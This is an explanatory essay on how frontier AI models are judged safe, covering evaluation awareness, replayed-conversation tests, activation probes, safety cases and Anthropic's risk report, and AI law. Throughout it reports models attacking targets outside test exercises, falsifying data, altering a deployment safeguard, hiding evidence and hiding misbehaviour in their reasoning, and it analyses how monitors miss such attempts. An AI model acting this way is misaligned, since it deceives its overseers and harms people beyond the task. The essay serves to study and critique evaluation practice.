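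The adjustment assumes that recognizing a test makes a model behave better. If recognition only ever makes a model behave worse, as it may have for some of Hsu and Arnesen's models, a clean result in a recognized test is still evidence of good behavior, and all 3,000 tests count. A certifier who doesn't know which effect recognition has must assume that it improves behavior, because that assumption is less favorable to the model.

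The same arithmetic helps when a model fails occasionally. In one of Apollo's tests, which simulated a research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If recognition explains the whole difference, so that Astra falsified data as often as Sol when it failed to recognize the test and never otherwise, it must have recognized the test in all but about 47 of the 10,000 runs. That is less unlikely than it sounds, because all the runs used the same scenario, and a model that recognizes it once may recognize it nearly every time. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction.

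Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a claim about safety "is only as sound as the eval behind it". At least one outside evaluator has acted on that principle, declining to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model too often talked about being tested (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026).

### More realistic tests

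The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to tell from real use. The UK's AI Security Institute tried this with GPT-6 Astra after the incidents of the summer of 2026. It built simulated cybersecurity exercises in which an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident, and used other AI models to simulate the outside world. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly forbade internet access.

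Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes it correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. The institute could not yet say how much this affected Astra's behavior. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of danger. But in the real incidents, other companies' models mistakenly described parts of their surroundings as simulated, so a model's belief that nothing is real is poor protection for the people it could harm.

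Even a perfect mock-up would not give a model a real chance to escape human control, and a capable model may know that testers would never give it one.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can build tests from real situations instead of inventing them. The Eastport panel's in-line testing fed an imaginary attack into real equipment. OpenAI does nearly the reverse by putting a new model into old conversations. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the new model write a replacement. Another AI model imitated the software tools' responses.

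A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of the tasks for GPT-6 Astra and in 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra changed a safeguard that allowed new software to go live only from an approved version. The monitor flagged nothing either model did as part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the rate of such behavior is about one task in 18,000. Leaving out the 9.6 percent of tasks in which Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness raises the bound only to about one in 16,000.

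These replays are much more convincing than invented scenarios, though models can still notice something odd. In the original conversations, signs of evaluation awareness appeared only 0.76 percent of the time. OpenAI also showed an AI judge pairs of transcripts, one original and one replayed, and asked which was real. The judge picked Astra's replay 42.6 percent of the time; a judge that could not tell them apart would pick it 50 percent of the time. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that recognizing tests does not explain the improvement, though it only covers cases where the models wrote down that recognition.

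Replays also have a subtler flaw. Li and colleagues found that models classify a conversation as a test or real use based partly on the style of the model that wrote it, and that Claude's conversations look more like real use to every model they tried. The effect remained even when they rewrote the last nine messages. A new model replaying an older one's work therefore works from a conversation it would not have written.

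The larger limit is that a replay can include only past events. OpenAI's tasks came from its own staff, and the company cautions that these tasks are a better guide to risks inside OpenAI than outside it.

### Signs inside the model

Researchers can also look for recognition directly. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they said the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. They subtracted one prompt's numbers from the other's in each pair and averaged the differences to get a direction that separates "real" from "test". They could then measure how far any new prompt lies along that direction.

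The method worked to some extent in all six models studied, which were open models far smaller than the leading ones. At the best layer, it ranked a test and a real conversation correctly more than 70 percent of the time. Yet when given 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty, each model showed no hint of recognition in at least 93.9 percent of its answers. The internal signs also barely predicted which prompts would produce a hint, with correlations below 0.19. A certifier who counts only what a model says about being tested could therefore miss most of its recognition, but the internal signs are not accurate enough to give the true count either.

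Altering the signs is more informative than reading them. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the numbers toward "test" as a model generated text, the model wrote more about being tested, so the signs affect its output. Other groups, including Anthropic, have found that altering such signs also changes behavior that matters for safety. Developers can therefore weaken a model's recognition of a test and see whether it behaves worse. If it does, some of its earlier good behavior depended on recognizing the test.

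A reassuring result from this experiment would be harder to interpret. The researchers may have weakened only part of the model's ability to recognize tests, or the change may have damaged the model in other ways. One of Heidari and colleagues' models sometimes returned nothing when the changes were strong. The altered model is also not the one the developer plans to release.

### When training hides the evidence

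Most of these measurements depend on what models write in their reasoning before they answer, and training can make that reasoning less revealing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

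The same thing could happen with evaluation awareness. A developer who found a model's frequent mentions of tests inconvenient could train it to stop mentioning them, and the figures in its next system card would improve. If the model still recognized as many tests as before, a certifier using the adjusted bound would count tests that should have been left out.

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals misbehavior less often than earlier models' reasoning did, although it is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the reasoning in training. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

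## 2024 to 2026: how developers and governments decide that a model is safe to release

Developers keep releasing new models even though they know the models recognize some of the tests. To justify a release, they now often combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that comes from industries where one accident can kill many people. Waymo relies on the same kind of argument before it releases new software.

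### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that an oil platform is safe enough to operate with a crew of 100. It divides this into narrower claims, such as that a gas fire will not reach the crew's quarters, and supports each one with evidence, such as a furnace test of the wall in between. An argument connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it would have to explain why a wall that survived two hours in a furnace would also survive an explosion followed by a fire. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also lists scope as a component. Scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds, so a case for a crew of 100 does not cover a crew of 200.

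Britain began licensing nuclear sites after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, and its inspectors later required a safety case from each operator. The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case too. Regulations made in 1992 barred a platform from operating until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

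The approach suits complicated systems because operators know their own plants better than any inspector does, and regulators don't have to write a rule for every design. But it also lets the operator choose how to argue that the system is safe.

### The Nimrod review

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a danger present in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before, but it missed this danger.

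Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had been flying for over thirty years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this and left about 40 percent of the hazards on their own list unresolved. He suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers.

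Nancy Leveson, who had proposed working backward from unacceptable outcomes, argued in 2011 that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system was unsafe.

Supporters can fairly reply that the Nimrod safety case failed the method's own standards, and that Haddon-Cave could identify its gaps because the authors had written down their reasoning. That defense holds only if a hostile reader sees the document before an accident and has the power to reject it.

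### How the idea reached AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments that a model is safe into four categories. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that safeguards would stop it. If neither is true, the developer has to argue from the model's observed behavior or an inspection of its internals that it could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't. For AI much more powerful than today's, the paper suggests deferring to AI advisers that have earned trust.

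The UK's AI Security Institute then developed templates. One, from late 2024, is for arguing that a model cannot add much to the danger of cyberattacks. The method is to list the ways an attacker might use the model, choose tasks to represent each, and test whether the model fails them. The conclusion is only as reliable as the list and the choice of tasks. Other researchers want AI developers to borrow more from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reworks some of the existing sketches with that aim, using deceptive models as its case study.

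Among developers, Anthropic adopted the idea early. In October 2024 it described parts of its updated safety policy as "inspired by safety case methodologies". A year later, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible". Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required such reports regularly.

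### Eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of July 15. Anthropic used the most capable of these, which it called Model 2, only internally. The 186-page report assesses misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Of its arguments, the one about misalignment is closest to a classic safety case.

Anthropic calls a model's computation misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of situations and "context-dependent" if it appears in only a few. The table simplifies the eight claims.

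| Claim | Main evidence | What rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** Models probably cannot undermine oversight without leaving signs. | In tests, they were poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. | Whether a model that was good at hiding would have shown it |
| **2.** Expected harm from known misalignment is low. | The misbehavior found so far came mostly from trying too hard to finish a task. | Whether the cases Anthropic missed are similar |
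| **3.** Unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. | Experience with earlier models, experiments with models trained to misbehave, and an assessment of each new model | Whether new models resemble old ones |
| **4.** Expected harm from unknown severe, context-dependent misalignment is low. | Similar evidence, plus the many steps a model would have to get right | How rare the dangerous situations are |
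| **5.** Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4. | Monitoring of the company's internal use | Whether a model would try repeatedly where monitors could see it |
| **6.** Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claim 3. | The same monitoring | Whether it would work when everything else had failed |
| **7.** The list of threats is sufficient. | Eight ways a model could do severe harm, such as corrupting its successors' training data | Whether the list is complete |
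| **8.** The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. | The difficulty of hiding it from monitors | Whether anyone would want to do it |

To estimate the total risk, Anthropic divides misalignment into types. For each type, it multiplies the probability that that type exists by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts many of the conclusions but disputes the reasoning behind several. He thinks Claim 6 is the weakest, because pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed would already have got past the monitors. Another of his objections also applies to the SDI simulators: handling eight threats you thought of is little evidence that you can handle a ninth.

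Claim 5 is stronger, but it depends on the chances of catching each attempt being independent. Suppose a model has to make ten attempts to do serious harm, and monitors have a 30 percent chance of catching each one. If those chances are independent, the monitors have about a 97 percent chance of catching at least one attempt. But if there is a 20 percent chance that the monitors cannot recognize this kind of attempt at all, the overall chance falls to about 78 percent, and further attempts can never raise it above 80 percent.

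Claim 1 supports most of the others. If models can hide what they do, the lack of observed misbehavior is no longer good evidence for claims 2 to 4, and the monitoring in claims 5 and 6 may fail as well. Anthropic acknowledges this dependence. It makes Claim 1 a possible common-cause failure in the argument, which an invented example can illustrate:

- If Claim 1 is true, there is a 1 percent chance of dangerous misalignment and a 10 percent chance that safeguards then fail, for a total risk of 0.1 percent.
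- If Claim 1 is false, the chances are 20 percent and 80 percent, for a total risk of 16 percent.
- If there is a 5 percent chance that Claim 1 is false, the overall risk is about 0.9 percent.

Averaging each factor before multiplying would give only 0.26 percent. Almost nine-tenths of the true figure comes from the unlikely case in which Claim 1 is wrong, so a certifier should examine that case most closely. As of August, Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the AI Security Institute. That is a large gap, because in one of the institute's tests that year a Claude agent hid evidence of what it had done.

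Taken together, the claims would put the risk at "very low", but Anthropic rated it "low" because it was less certain than before. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about its models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic gave no number for either rating, just as the Office of Technology Assessment gave none for its "significant probability" of failure.

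### Which arguments weaken

Claims 1 and 4 depend on what models are unable to do, and such arguments get weaker as models improve. Once every model passes a test, the test can no longer show that a new one lacks the ability it measures. Anthropic has already run into this with Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

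Claims 2 and 3 rely mainly on observed behavior, which becomes weaker evidence as models get better at recognizing tests. Anthropic also inspects its models' internals when assessing Claim 3, but none of the eight claims rests on inspection alone. Inspection could become more valuable as models improve, if researchers' understanding of the internals keeps up.

Claims 5 and 6 rely on safeguards. This kind of argument need not weaken as AI becomes more capable, because more capable AI can also make better monitors, but the safeguards have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month failure that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. A safety case that cited those filters would have been wrong about the contractors' exchanges, however well the filters performed in tests.

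The summer's incidents raise the same doubt about monitoring. thezvi points out that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs before Anthropic noticed. According to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, the earliest attack happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Monitoring may have been lighter in these tests than in the company's ordinary work, but the tests are still the best available evidence on whether Anthropic would notice a rare and serious event, and it noticed only after a prompt from outside.

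### Limited release

Developers can also collect evidence by releasing a model to a few users first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro. It published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model the same month. In June it released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that pass risky questions to a less capable model. It released Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)).

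How much this reveals about rare failures depends first on the number of uses. Suppose 40 partners each give a model 2,500 tasks a day for a month, or three million tasks in total. If nothing goes wrong, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below one in a million. If the public then gives the model 100 million tasks a day, it could still fail 100 times on the first day. The developer would need about 300 million tasks in the first stage to have a 95 percent chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that happens once in 100 million tasks.

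The early users also have to resemble the later ones. Security teams at large companies will reveal a lot about how a model handles network code but very little about how it responds to a lonely teenager or a terrorist. The limited release has to last longer than it takes to notice a failure. The public release in June came two months after the limited one in April, which is less time than the earliest attack went undetected.

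The model should also stay the same between stages of a release. The National Research Council reported that in the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration traced 242 medical device recalls to faulty software, and that in 192 of them programmers had introduced the defect during maintenance. Anthropic's partners started with Mythos Preview, but the public got Fable 5 with new safeguards, so the partners' experience only partly applied to the public release.

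Even if a limited release goes perfectly, a developer learns nothing from it about failures that the developer could not survive. A limited release also cannot test models like Model 2, which a company uses internally and never releases. Several of the eight threats Anthropic lists would begin inside the company, where a model could sabotage safety research or copy itself to outside computers.

### The developer as its own judge

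Parnas complained that SDIO had asked people with a stake in missile defense whether it would work. The conflict of interest is greater for AI developers, who both write the safety case and decide whether to accept it. Anthropic has taken some steps to limit this. According to the company, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to balance the interests of shareholders, can now ask for an outside review of a risk report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. The trust did not ask for a review in August. The report does include one by Claude, a very odd choice of reviewer because it is Anthropic's own model. That review raised the useful concern that Anthropic may have trained its models toward the same assessment it uses to judge them.

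The most important outside reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the company's models posed very little risk by automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

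However, METR works on terms that the developer sets. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 before release relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on ten business days of access to the model. METR was not paid for this work, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary (METR, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

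Reviewers saw far more confidential material for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The reason is respectable, as was the Pentagon's for withholding three chapters of the congressional study of SDI, but readers have to take the reviewers' word for the conclusion. Redaction mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

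In the 1980s Congress could get assessments of SDI from the Office of Technology Assessment, which had no stake in the program. Congress closed the office in 1995. In Britain, the AI Security Institute now does some of this work for AI models, but it cannot stop a release.

### Commitments that changed

SDIO lowered its goal when it could not show that it would reach the original one. AI developers have also changed what they promise. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer contains that unconditional promise. The company now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following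 those recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has promised to follow some of the stricter recommendations if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Since 2025, OpenAI's policy has likewise allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

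This may be sound strategy, but it changes what the safety case has to prove. The old promise required evidence that a model was safe enough. Under the new reasoning, a release could be justified even if the model failed that standard, because stopping would leave AI development to someone worse. SDIO's lower goal also meant that the country would depend less on the software, whereas lowering a promise about AI does not make a failure any less harmful.

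Anthropic has also reworded the thresholds that call for stronger precautions. The research threshold is now met if models could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. If effective computing scale normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the pace. But judging whether AI has helped to double the pace requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without it, and METR's disagreement shows how much room that leaves for dispute. thezvi objects that the revised threshold for new biological weapons considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, and ignores other ways it could help. He expects companies to rewrite any threshold that they cross without obvious harm.

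Developers have sometimes made decisions against their own interest. Anthropic did so when it moved its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Axios also reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Thresholds are supposed to work this way, with developers treating missing evidence as a reason to wait.

### How safe is safe enough?

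Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering, including "safety case", while dropping the strict limits that went with it. They compare the developers' approach with that of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people exposed, with a design target at least a thousand times lower. He also thought engineers should calculate the risk and society should decide whether to accept it.

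Khlaaf and West write mainly about military AI, but ordinary AI development also provides evidence for their point. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared Anthropic's thresholds at the time with a reference range of 0.00000001 to 0.01 percent a year and found that they were probably above the top of that range. Christiano's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover in the next year would put the industry hundreds of times above the top of that range.

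Developers can answer that nobody knows how to calculate the yearly probability that an AI model causes a catastrophe. Unlike a nuclear plant, a model has no pumps or valves with failure records, and by the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent a year would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe. This explains why risk reports use words like "low", but it is a poor reason for releasing a model, because a nuclear operator who could not estimate the risk would not get a license.

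Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties, rather than developers, to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to this. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign, sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter define in advance what risk they consider acceptable, send the Commission a report on each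 systemic-risk model, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue and order it to withdraw a model, but the developer does not need the Commission's approval before release.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which would cover a case like Model 2. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 53, an incident is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. In Anthropic's policy, the word refers to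 much larger harms, such as threats to human existence, and the legal definition is left to separate documents. The policy's "low" rating therefore doesn't indicate how likely a model is to contribute to 60 deaths.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a version without that ban.

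None of these laws requires a public body to certify a frontier model before release. Regulators can demand documents, punish false statements and, in Europe, withdraw a model after release. These powers resemble California's over Waymo, and they work well for failures that people survive. Britain may eventually go further. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", that would include independent checks on AI. He has indicated that the principles should come before a British law, and has not yet said who would do the checks or whether the checkers could refuse a release.
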